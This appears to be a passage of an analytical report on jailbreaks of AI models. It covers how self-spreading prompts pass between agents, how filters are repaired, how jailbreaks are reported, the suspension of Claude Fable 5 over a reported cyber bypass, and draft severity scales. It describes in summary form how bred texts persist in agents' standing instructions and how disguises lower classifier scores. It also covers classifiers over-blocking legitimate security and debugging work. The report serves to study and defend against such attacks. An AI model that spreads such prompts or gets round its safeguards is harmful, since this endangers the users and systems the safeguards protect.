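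R = contacts × chance of passing it on × miss rate.

Suppose an infected agent reaches 20 others, and a quarter of them would pass the text on. Without a filter, each infected agent infects 5 more on average (R = 5), and the fifth round produces 3,125 new infections. With a filter that misses 10% of these messages, R falls to 0.5, and one infected agent leads to an average of one further infection across all later rounds (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on). Any miss rate below 20% would keep R under 1. Such a filter can stop an outbreak even though a person looking for a single harmful answer could get past it within a few dozen tries.

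This calculation assumes that each message has an independent chance of being caught. That is plausible if every agent rewords the text, but a filter usually classifies identical text the same way. If agents copy the text word for word and the filter misses that wording, it will miss nearly every copy. When all the agents use that filter, R goes back to 5.

Using different filters helps. If ten filters are equally common and the text gets past only one, just two of the 20 contacts are exposed, and R is 0.5 again. If it gets past three, R is 1.5 and the text spreads. Attacks on one model often work on others, so ten filters from different suppliers may share weaknesses. Agents at one company also probably use the same filter and talk mostly to each other, which could allow a local outbreak even if R is low across the whole population.

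The spread of a bypass prompt depends as much on how many contacts each agent has as on the filter. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of AI agents that trade on simulated markets, points out that making an attack ten times less likely to succeed does not reduce its spread if each agent also reaches ten times as many others. On a forum where every agent reads every post, the number of contacts grows with the population. The study calculates that even the most resistant model in the study would be past the threshold for sustained spread with more than ten agents on such a forum.

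Other defences lower other parts of R. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) divides it into five factors:

R = contact rate × time active × chance of delivery × chance that the text works × chance that it persists.

Isolating agents lowers the contact rate, and quarantining suspicious messages lowers the chance of delivery. If agents can't change the files they load at startup, the text is less likely to survive a restart. Quick detection shortens the time an infected agent is active. According to the paper, the formula assumes agents act independently, which isn't true when many of them share the same underlying systems. It also assumes a nearly unlimited supply of uninfected agents. In the simulated populations of *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), R fell below 1 as that supply ran out.

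### How easily text spreads between agents in practice

Papadopoulos and colleagues used a program to develop self-spreading texts by repeatedly altering the most successful ones, then tested them in a chain of agents that met in pairs. After each conversation, the agents remembered only what they had saved in files. Agents that had saved the text in their standing instructions infected 55% of the agents they met. Those that had saved it in an ordinary file infected 17%, mostly because they never brought it up. By the same logic as the formula for R, the text would tend to spread if each agent met more than about two others in the first case, or six in the second.

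When agents reworded a text, it often lost its original point within a few steps. The texts that lasted generally contained instructions to copy them exactly. A filter can easily block exact copies of a text that someone has already identified, so an attacker has to choose between a text that keeps its meaning and one that is hard to recognise.

A short warning about self-spreading ideas, placed in the agents' standing instructions, stopped nearly all infections, and it kept working when Papadopoulos and colleagues tried to breed texts that could overcome it. Susceptibility also varied widely between models, and more capable models weren't always more resistant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the texts in the test, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

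The texts did much worse in a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, and unrelated posts weakened the text's effect. Only a version that relied partly on ordinary malicious software had moderate success. On the real Moltbook, the researchers found several attempts but no evidence of a very successful one. They call the risk real but currently limited. That seems fair, although their breeding method was simple and a determined attacker might do better.

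### The race to repair a filter

When a jailbreak starts to spread, the company has to notice it, confirm that it works, retrain the filter, check the new version for false alarms and deploy it. The total delay is

time to repair = detection + confirmation + retraining + checking and deployment.

Suppose the number of people using a jailbreak doubles every two days, starting from one. If a company takes 20 days to repair its filter, 1,024 people will be using the jailbreak by then, compared with 32 if the repair takes 10 days. Halving the delay reduces the number of users by about 97%.

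Filters need repairs even when no jailbreak spreads suddenly, because the mix of jailbreaks changes. Piet and colleagues trained a filter on data from early 2023 and did not update it. Over the next nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

That figure depends partly on a model of how people choose jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues had no access to a company's traffic, so they simulated most of the attacks using votes from a website that ranked jailbreaks. They assumed that half the choices came from novices, who pick a prompt in proportion to its total votes, and half from experienced users, who pick in proportion to the votes it gained recently. If prompt A has 900 votes and gained one today, while prompt B has 100 and gained nine, a novice chooses A 90% of the time and an experienced user chooses it 10% of the time. Real users may behave differently, and the simulated users didn't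 try to evade the filter.

The repair that took the researchers the least effort needed no new human labels. Each week, the filter labelled the latest messages, and the researchers retrained it on those labels. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, this cut the average miss rate from about 4% to 0.3%, the same as retraining with correct labels. It worked because new jailbreaks mostly resembled old ones. When the researchers started with one week of correctly labelled data instead of a month, they ended up training the filter on its own mistakes, and at a false alarm rate of 1% it did slightly worse than a filter they never retrained.

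Self-labelling also failed against new kinds of attack. The filter caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that had produced harmful answers using two automated methods absent from its training data. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second detector that ignores what a jailbreak looks like. It starts with prompts that have already produced a harmful answer, separates the reusable part of each from the harmful request, and tries that part with ten other harmful requests on a small model. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the detector reports a jailbreak. It caught 51% and 79% of the same two sets of prompts.

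This method is useful for confirming a suspected jailbreak, but it had a false alarm rate of about 1%. A service with 10 million exchanges a day would get about 100,000 false alarms daily. Analysts could probably make that number manageable by grouping messages that share the same reusable part. A widely shared jailbreak would stand out because it would appear many times, but one kept private might appear only once.

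### Retraining on a few examples

Once a company has confirmed a jailbreak, it may have only one or two examples to train on. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether that is enough. For each of six attack strategies, they gave a language model one successful example and had it write up to 1,000 imitations with other harmful requests. They then retrained an input classifier on the imitations and ordinary messages.

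The retrained classifier cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on new prompts that used the same strategies, and by 93.6% on altered versions of the strategies. An attack counted as successful if an automated judge found that the prompt had produced a harmful response. Much of the improvement came from the imitations. When the classifier was trained only on the original examples, repeated many times, the average success rate across both sets of prompts was 12%, compared with about 1.3% with all the imitations. Filters based on character patterns also did well against the original strategies, but lost more of their effectiveness when the attacks changed.

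These results support Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. However, Peng and colleagues chose the altered versions in advance, so nobody adapted their attacks in response to the retrained classifier's outputs. They acknowledge that attackers who knew the repair method might design attacks to evade it.

A repair can also create new false alarms. Peng and colleagues adjusted the threshold to hold the refusal rate steady, and refusals of harmless WildChat messages rose only slightly. But they note that including WildChat messages in the retraining probably helped, so the increase might be larger on other traffic. Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreaks were close in meaning to harmless prompts for role-playing games, so people who play such games could be among the first to be wrongly refused after a hasty repair.

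Peng and colleagues say that rapid response suits cases where each failure does little damage, or where an attacker needs help over a long period. It may not be enough if a single answer can cause serious harm. The company also has to find out about the jailbreak, and it may never do so if an attacker gets what they need from one quiet conversation.

### Reports from outside researchers

Companies can learn about jailbreaks sooner if the people who find them report them. Bounties encourage this by paying for reports, which also gives finders an alternative to selling the jailbreaks. Anthropic has written that a lack of legitimate, well-paid channels for reporting is a risk for this reason.

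Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the current arrangements for reporting jailbreaks work badly. In August 2026, they wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that offered any concrete way to report them. OpenAI's bounty programme for weapons-related jailbreaks requires a non-disclosure agreement, and so does Anthropic's. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google told users to report problems through its products, but the forms had no place to describe a jailbreak technique.

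The non-disclosure agreements may also prevent someone who reports a jailbreak to one company from warning others whose models it works on, so their filters stay unrepaired. Companies grade the reports themselves, mostly by unpublished criteria, and have a reason to play down flaws that would embarrass them. They may be reluctant to acknowledge reports at all, because a written record could later help prove negligence in a lawsuit.

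Anthropic also lets anyone report cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 without a non-disclosure agreement. It opened this channel after the US government suspended access to the model over a reported cyber jailbreak. Finders may tell other affected companies and can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. They are not paid, and the channel does not cover other models or other kinds of jailbreak.

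Both critics have a stake, since Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. Some of their evidence comes from their own experience, and companies might describe the same events differently. But outsiders can check which companies run a reporting programme and on what terms, and those facts support much of the complaint.

### How much to keep secret

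There is a good case for some secrecy, because if someone publishes a powerful jailbreak before the company has repaired its filter, anyone can use it to collect dangerous information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, and want non-disclosure agreements to keep covering full prompts and harmful answers. But they also want the agreements to let researchers inform governments and other affected companies, and describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period.

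For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them by a common standard, and notify all the affected companies at once. It would also pay finders and publish statistics on how long repairs take. Their model is the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws in this way since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the same centre.

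The comparison with software has limits. A software update can often remove a flaw completely, and publishing the details afterwards endangers mainly people who haven't installed the update. A retrained filter blocks the known jailbreak and many of its variants, but small changes in wording revived jailbreaks that GPT-3.5 had learned to refuse. Publishing the details may therefore help attackers even after a repair, particularly against companies with weaker filters. A clearinghouse would also need very good security, because it would hold many working jailbreaks in one place.

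These are reasons to keep the prompts secret for longer than a software flaw, perhaps indefinitely if they concern weapons of mass harm. They are much weaker reasons to hide how many universal jailbreaks a company has received, how serious they were, or how many days it took to repair them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the clearinghouse to publish those figures for each model. The figures would do little to help an attacker find a new jailbreak, though a long average repair time might show which company to try first.

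## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the rating of jailbreaks

In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 was offline for almost three weeks because of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, but the US government treated it as a matter of national security. There was no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. AI companies have since drafted two rating scales, and the Fable 5 case is a good test of both.

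### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5. The two share one underlying model and differ mainly in their safeguards. Anthropic describes the model as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, for use in defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for general use, and Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before the launch.

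The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to copy its abilities). Anthropic said it had red-teamed them extensively, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, found a way past the cybersecurity safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

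The government learned of the Amazon report and acted three days after the launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company received an export control directive at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. The letter cited national security authorities but gave no specific details of the concern. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

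Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown.

An export control is an odd remedy for a flaw in a filter, because it restricts who may use the model without fixing the flaw. If Anthropic had been able to keep serving Americans, an American criminal could still have used the bypass. The directive also covered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards to bypass and which only selected organisations could use. The government may have chosen an export control more because it had the power to impose one than because it expected an attack from abroad.

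Over the following two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier. On 26 June, the government approved access to Mythos 5, the less guarded of the two models, for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, so a cybersecurity request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

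The margin catches harmful requests that the classifier has scored slightly too low. It also means that a jailbreak must lower a request's score further to get past the classifier. To illustrate this second purpose, suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100. Clearly harmful requests score at least 80, ambiguous ones 50 to 80, probably harmless ones 30 to 50, and clearly safe ones below 30. The company would set the threshold at 50 without a margin, but adding one lowers it to 30.

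Now an attacker finds a disguise that lowers any score by 40 points. A harmful request that used to score 80 now scores 40, which gets it past a threshold of 50 but not one of 30. With the margin in place, the disguise only helps requests that originally scored below 70. Those are either ambiguous or probably harmless, so the attacker gains little. But the margin also blocks every honest request that scores between 30 and 50.

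A safety margin is most useful against attacks that lower a classifier's score only a little. In the example, a disguise that lowers scores by 60 points gets the same harmful request through at either threshold. If the request is in a code or language the filter can't process, the score may be close to zero, and no practical margin would be wide enough to catch it.

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they unblock. A minor jailbreak unblocks requests inside the safety margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones, without reaching the core harmful behaviour. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks a specific harmful behaviour, and Anthropic typically rates its severity as low to moderate because the attacker can do only that one thing. A universal jailbreak unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviour. Unlike the standards used in FAR.AI's and Anthropic's tests, this definition sets no numerical threshold,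 so two people could disagree about whether a technique meets it.

### Four categories of cybersecurity use

Shortly after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a second post explaining what its cybersecurity classifiers are supposed to block. Anthropic divides requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, malware | Block all |
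| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many, but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow |

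Even the prohibited category includes work that defenders do. Security teams, for example, regularly practise evading detection to test their own alarms. Anthropic prohibits these requests because it thinks they help attackers far more than defenders and often appear in real attacks. The high-risk category is harder to justify to the people it affects, because it covers much of the everyday work of professional penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems and report how they did it. Anthropic acknowledges that the difference between legitimate and harmful work here is who does it and with whose permission.

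The most delicate distinction is between vulnerability searches that should be allowed and those that should be blocked. Anthropic wants to allow much of this work, because the security community has long held that defenders gain more than attackers when someone finds a flaw and reports it responsibly. It wants to block only searches for flaws that other widely available models would miss. This aim is sensible but hard to implement with a classifier. A user might write "Check this code for security problems" whether the code contains a beginner's mistake or a flaw that only Fable 5 could find. An input classifier can't distinguish these cases, because it runs before the model has analyzed the code. An exchange classifier can detect the flaw once the model describes it, but must also determine whether another company's model would have found it, and the answer can change with each new release.

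This is probably one reason for the wide margin. A company that can't draw a line precisely can draw it well inside the safe area and accept the complaints.

### Was it a serious jailbreak?

Anthropic classifies the Amazon bypass as minor, mainly on the basis of a comparison with weaker models. It found that many of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it names, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the single flaw. If attackers could get the same help from models that were still available, suspending Fable 5 did little to keep that help from them.

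This is good evidence about the particular results in the report but weaker evidence about the technique. Researchers can prove that a filter has a hole by using a software flaw that Haiku 4.5 can exploit, so they have no need to look for more dangerous ones. The more important test would be to use the same bypass on software with flaws that no weaker model can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos-level models, but its post doesn't describe a test of this kind or how Anthropic prompted the weaker models. The prompts matter because a model has a much easier job if someone has pointed it to the right piece of code than if it has to search a large program.

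This account also conflicts somewhat with Anthropic's own categories. Finding flaws that other models can find is low-risk dual use, so a bypass that allows it falls inside the margin. But the post on the categories lists exploit development as high-risk, with no exception for exploits that other models could write, and the code in the Amazon report demonstrated an exploit. A short demonstration is arguably a normal part of reporting a flaw, since it shows the software's owner that the problem is real. Anthropic calls the work routine and defensive, and the episode a borderline case, which seems about right for the code, if a little generous.

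The government's reasoning is harder to assess, since its letter gave Anthropic no specifics. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* summarises the concern as a fear that a jailbroken frontier model would put offensive cyber capabilities in the wrong hands. There is a reasonable case for acting quickly. On 12 June, officials had a report of a weakness in the safeguards, the model was more capable at hacking than any built before it, and nobody could be sure how far the weakness extended. Officials could reverse a short suspension, but perhaps not the damage from a successful attack on a bank or a power grid.

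If governments followed this argument consistently, very few powerful models would stay in use. Expert testers have broken every system they tried, so at almost any time some powerful model has a known jailbreak of uncertain severity. A government would have to suspend each such model until it knew how serious the flaw was. If it suspends only some of them, it has to choose based on what the jailbreak gives an attacker, which Anthropic's comparison is meant to assess.

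Outsiders have had little evidence about how dangerous the bypass was. At least one independent expert, Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty programme, has seen parts of the report and discussed them on a podcast, according to Resilient Cyber. Researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the repair, and Anthropic reports that they found both versions extraordinarily strong. The finding is notable because the same department had sent the directive, but it favours Anthropic and reaches the public through Anthropic. The end of the export controls doesn't show how dangerous the bypass was either, because the government may have concluded that it had never been dangerous, or that it had been dangerous until Anthropic repaired the filter.

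### Other claims of a bypass

Besides the Amazon report, the well-known jailbreaker "Pliny the Liberator" announced a jailbreak of Fable 5, which Resilient Cyber describes as alleged. On 30 June, Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak of the model and that the jailbreaks reported so far were minor. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak that summer either, using the fixed collection of attacks described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

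These statements don't necessarily contradict each other, because someone can honestly call a single forbidden-looking answer a jailbreak while Anthropic honestly calls it minor. To judge whether such a claim matters, a reader would need to know how many kinds of request the technique works on and whether the answers are correct and go beyond what a source without safeguards would provide, none of which can be learned from a screenshot of one answer.

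Fable 5's fallback to Opus 4.8 makes claimed bypasses harder to verify, because a copied answer or a cropped screenshot doesn't show which model wrote it. An answer that someone presents as proof of a bypass could have come from Opus 4.8 after the classifier worked as intended.

### What the repair did

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the specific technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the company says, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI independently verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic claims in its post only that CAISI tested the safeguards and thought they were strong.

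The figure applies to one technique. Anthropic gives no figure for altered versions of it, which an attacker would try next. In Peng and colleagues' tests, retrained filters stopped altered versions of attacks somewhat less often than the originals.

Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could identify the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. A user who repeats the experiment may therefore still get much the same list of flaws, unless Opus 4.8 declines. This is consistent with the design, since the classifiers exist to withhold what only Fable 5 can do, and Anthropic argues that the reported technique never reached those capabilities. But if Anthropic was right about the bypass, the benefit of the new classifier is hard to see, because it mostly blocks help that is also available from Opus 4.8.

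Anthropic says that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The company lists debugging as a benign use that its classifiers are not supposed to block, so the fix extended the filter beyond the dual-use categories to ordinary programming. Anthropic hasn't said how large the increase is, but it says it will keep refining the classifier to reduce these errors.

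The fallback makes a false alarm less disruptive than a refusal would be. A programmer whose request sets off the classifier still gets an answer from Opus 4.8, which was Anthropic's best publicly available model not long before. The difference in quality may be small for simple debugging, but it is larger for people who chose Fable 5 because their problem was too hard for Opus 4.8.

### Complaints about blocking

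Security researchers had been complaining before the repair. Resilient Cyber reports that many were frustrated with the classifiers because they blocked legitimate defensive work. When its author used Fable 5 to look for recent literature on jailbreaks for his article, a classifier moved him to Opus 4.8.

These complaints and Anthropic's launch figures can both be accurate, because the figures average over all users. The Decoder and others reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. Suppose 4% of sessions involve security work, and the classifiers interrupt three quarters of those and 1% of all others. They would then interrupt just under 4% of sessions overall. Anthropic could truthfully report that over 95% of sessions were unaffected, even though most security researchers found the model close to unusable for their work.

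The figure of up to 5% is also hard to compare with the 0.05% of harmless queries that Anthropic's earlier classifiers refused, because it counts sessions with at least one flag, and a session can contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests, each with an independent 0.25% chance of being flagged, about 5% of sessions would contain at least one flag. The rate per request would then be five times the old rate, not a hundred. Fable 5's classifiers also cover more subjects than the old ones did. Knowing the actual rate per request would allow a fair comparison.

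At launch, Anthropic hardly tried to separate good requests from bad in biology and chemistry. Most requests in these fields went to Opus 4.8, according to gmagazine, because the company feared that answers to dual-use questions could help malicious users. It planned a trusted access programme that would give approved biologists Fable 5 without these safeguards, and it has since published an update, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. A filter that redirects most of a field can be very robust, as Anthropic's overly strict 2025 prototype was, but this one also redirected requests from biologists who only wanted help with their homework or cancer research.

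### Anthropic's draft scale

For nearly two decades, the software industry has used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate the severity of security flaws. It gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10, so that suppliers and customers can agree on which to fix first. After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a similar system for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Amazon's researchers had found the bypass that led to the suspension.

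Anthropic published the draft, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), in July 2026. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor finds the level by scoring the jailbreak on four axes and adding the points.

Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The highest score, 4, is for expert-level output or output that greatly speeds up experts, if misusing it would have severe consequences. Unreliable output lowers the score. If a jailbroken model lists 50 supposed flaws and only two are real, the attacker still needs expertise to pick them out.

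Breadth measures how many targets, tasks or kinds of attack a technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.

Ease of weaponisation measures how much work it takes to run an attack once someone knows the technique. It concerns skill with language models, whereas capability gain concerns skill in hacking. A jailbreak could be very hard to use and still let the few people who can use it do something that would impress an expert.

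Discoverability measures how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A technique that is already public gets full points, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, gets none. The score can therefore rise as soon as someone posts the technique on a forum, even if the model and the filter haven't changed.

If a jailbreak provides no capability gain, scoring stops and it is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off the model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of a standard database attack, like those in common tutorials, is CJS-0.

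The total sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise but not lower. They may raise it, for instance, if the jailbreak has produced a critical flaw in widely used software, if there is no quick way to fix it, or if it becomes more dangerous in combination with other known problems. The ban on lowering the level is a sensible precaution, since companies apply the scale to their own products and are more likely to be tempted to rate a jailbreak too low than too high.

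### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in free logging software that a vast number of programs used. When the flaw became public in December 2021, attackers could use it to take control of computers all over the world. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model to make it find the flaw. In two of the three versions, this happens in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool can find the flaw, and the jailbreak is severe. In the third, the model does the same thing today, but every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

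This rule correctly measures what one jailbreak adds, since a filter protects nobody by withholding what any search engine provides. But it can miss a danger that several companies create together. Suppose three companies have equally capable models, and each model has a jailbreak that produces the same dangerous help. Each jailbreak adds nothing to what the other two provide, so each company could rate its own at zero, even though the three together have given attackers something new.

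The least careful company can also set everyone's baseline for what counts as already available. If assessors include whatever Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro will do under one of the cheap jailbreaks that FAR.AI found, a jailbreak of a better guarded model with the same abilities looks harmless. Anthropic's draft refers to comparable resources that are publicly deployed, and it would be clearer if it specified whether this means other models as their makers intend them to work or as attackers can actually use them. The first reading would raise a jailbreak's score and give companies more reason to repair their filters, while the second would better describe the attacker's real choices.

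### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, proposed its own scale. It released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework and invited comments until 21 December. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, it advised against relying on the framework in the meantime. Kumari's *Explained* adds that the Forum intended to test this version against different jailbreaks.

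The framework also has four axes, each scored from 0 to 3. Two describe how severe a jailbreak is, and two describe how likely someone is to find and use it.

| Axis | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | Comparable to the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated categories of attack |
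| Ease of deployment | Needs constant steering by a highly skilled person | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The points add up to a rating from low to critical. Here too, capability gain matters most, and Tom's Hardware describes it as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. It gives the example of an attack that knocks a website offline by flooding it with traffic. Criminals already sell this as a service, so a jailbroken model that can do it adds no capability. If the model could organise a more effective attack than the ones for sale, the score would rise. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, and that the company should deal with it through its usual policies and ordinary security ratings.

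The two scales are so alike that Tom's Hardware wondered whether Anthropic had helped with the second, though it found no confirmation. One difference is that the top score for capability gain in Anthropic's draft depends on whether the output would help an expert, while in the Forum's it depends on whether the jailbroken model performs like one with no safeguards. The Forum's version is probably easier to test, because the developer can run the same tasks on a copy without safeguards and compare the results. But it measures danger less well, because a model with no safeguards may still be too weak to do much harm. The rule about existing tools has to correct for that.

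### Scoring the Fable 5 bypass

Neither scale existed on 12 June, but the illustrative scores below apply the Forum's axes to the Amazon bypass under each side's assumptions. The technique revealed several vulnerabilities, but within one kind of task, so it gets 1 for scope. The 2 for deployment is a guess, because how much steering the technique needed is not public. It gets 1 for discovery because skilled researchers found it and did not share it widely. Both columns use the same values for these three axes because the two sides had no evident disagreement about them.

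| Axis | Anthropic's assumptions | Government's worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 3 |
| Capability scope | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of deployment | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of discovery | 1 | 1 |
| Result | Lowest rating, because the gain is zero | 7 of 12 points |

Under Anthropic's assumptions, its own scale gives the same result, CJS-0, and the bypass would then have needed a log entry and an ordinary fix. Under the worst assumptions, the bypass is a serious problem even though it is fairly narrow. It would become more serious if the technique leaked, because a full score for discovery would raise the total to 9.

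The whole difference comes from capability gain. In Anthropic's draft, the other axes count only if the gain is above zero, and then they count in full. With the values in the table, a gain of 1 instead of 0 would therefore raise the total from zero to five points. This makes the scale most sensitive to the question on which the two sides disagreed, whether the bypass gave attackers anything new. An assessor who thinks Fable 5 found the flaws slightly faster than Opus 4.8 would have, or with fewer false leads, could justify a 1. Another could call the difference negligible and score it 0.

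So a shared scale would not have ended the argument in June, but it might have improved it, because both sides would have had to state what they believed about capability gain. Testers could check those beliefs by taking a set of flaws of increasing difficulty, trying the bypass on Fable 5 and straightforward requests on the weaker models, and finding the difficulty at which the weaker models start to fail. CAISI's researchers or others could do this in days. The letter of 12 June contained no such claim for Anthropic to test.

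### What a rating leaves open

Even a correct rating of a jailbreak doesn't account for the system it is used on. Resilient Cyber compares a customer service chatbot with an AI agent that can act on a company's live systems. The same technique, with the same score, is a nuisance in the chatbot but possibly a disaster in the agent. Kumari reports that Microsoft would judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, rather than by the technique alone.

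Ratings of software flaws have a mixed record for similar reasons. CVSS scores don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw, or whether attackers can reach the affected machine. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that fixing flaws in order of CVSS severity was no better than picking them at random, and notes that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced deadlines based on CVSS scores with a method that considers more context. Security teams now often add an estimate of how likely criminals are to exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. Nobody has an equivalent for jailbreaks, and one would be difficult to build because a successful jailbreak may leave traces only in one AI company's records, while exploited software flaws leave them on many victims' computers.

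The companies that drafted both scales also sell the models, and they are best placed to run the tests that determine capability gain, the most important axis. Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent owner for the scale, such as OWASP, a security organisation that is developing a broader scoring system for flaws in AI. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of that project, so he isn't neutral either. Independent ownership would help with the wording of the rules, but it would do less for the scores unless the assessors also had access to the models and the reported techniques.

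The scales also rate only how much a jailbreak could help attackers, not how many harmless requests the fix will block, though a company responding to a report has to weigh both. In the Fable 5 case, a bypass that Anthropic considered minor led to a classifier that interrupts more programmers. Whether that trade was worthwhile depends on the number of false alarms, which neither scale measures.

Neither scale specifies the level at which a government should restrict a model, how long the restriction should last, or what a company must show to get it lifted. Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, and to have staff watching the main reporting channels around the clock. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, so that officials can test them before a release instead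 of three days after it.
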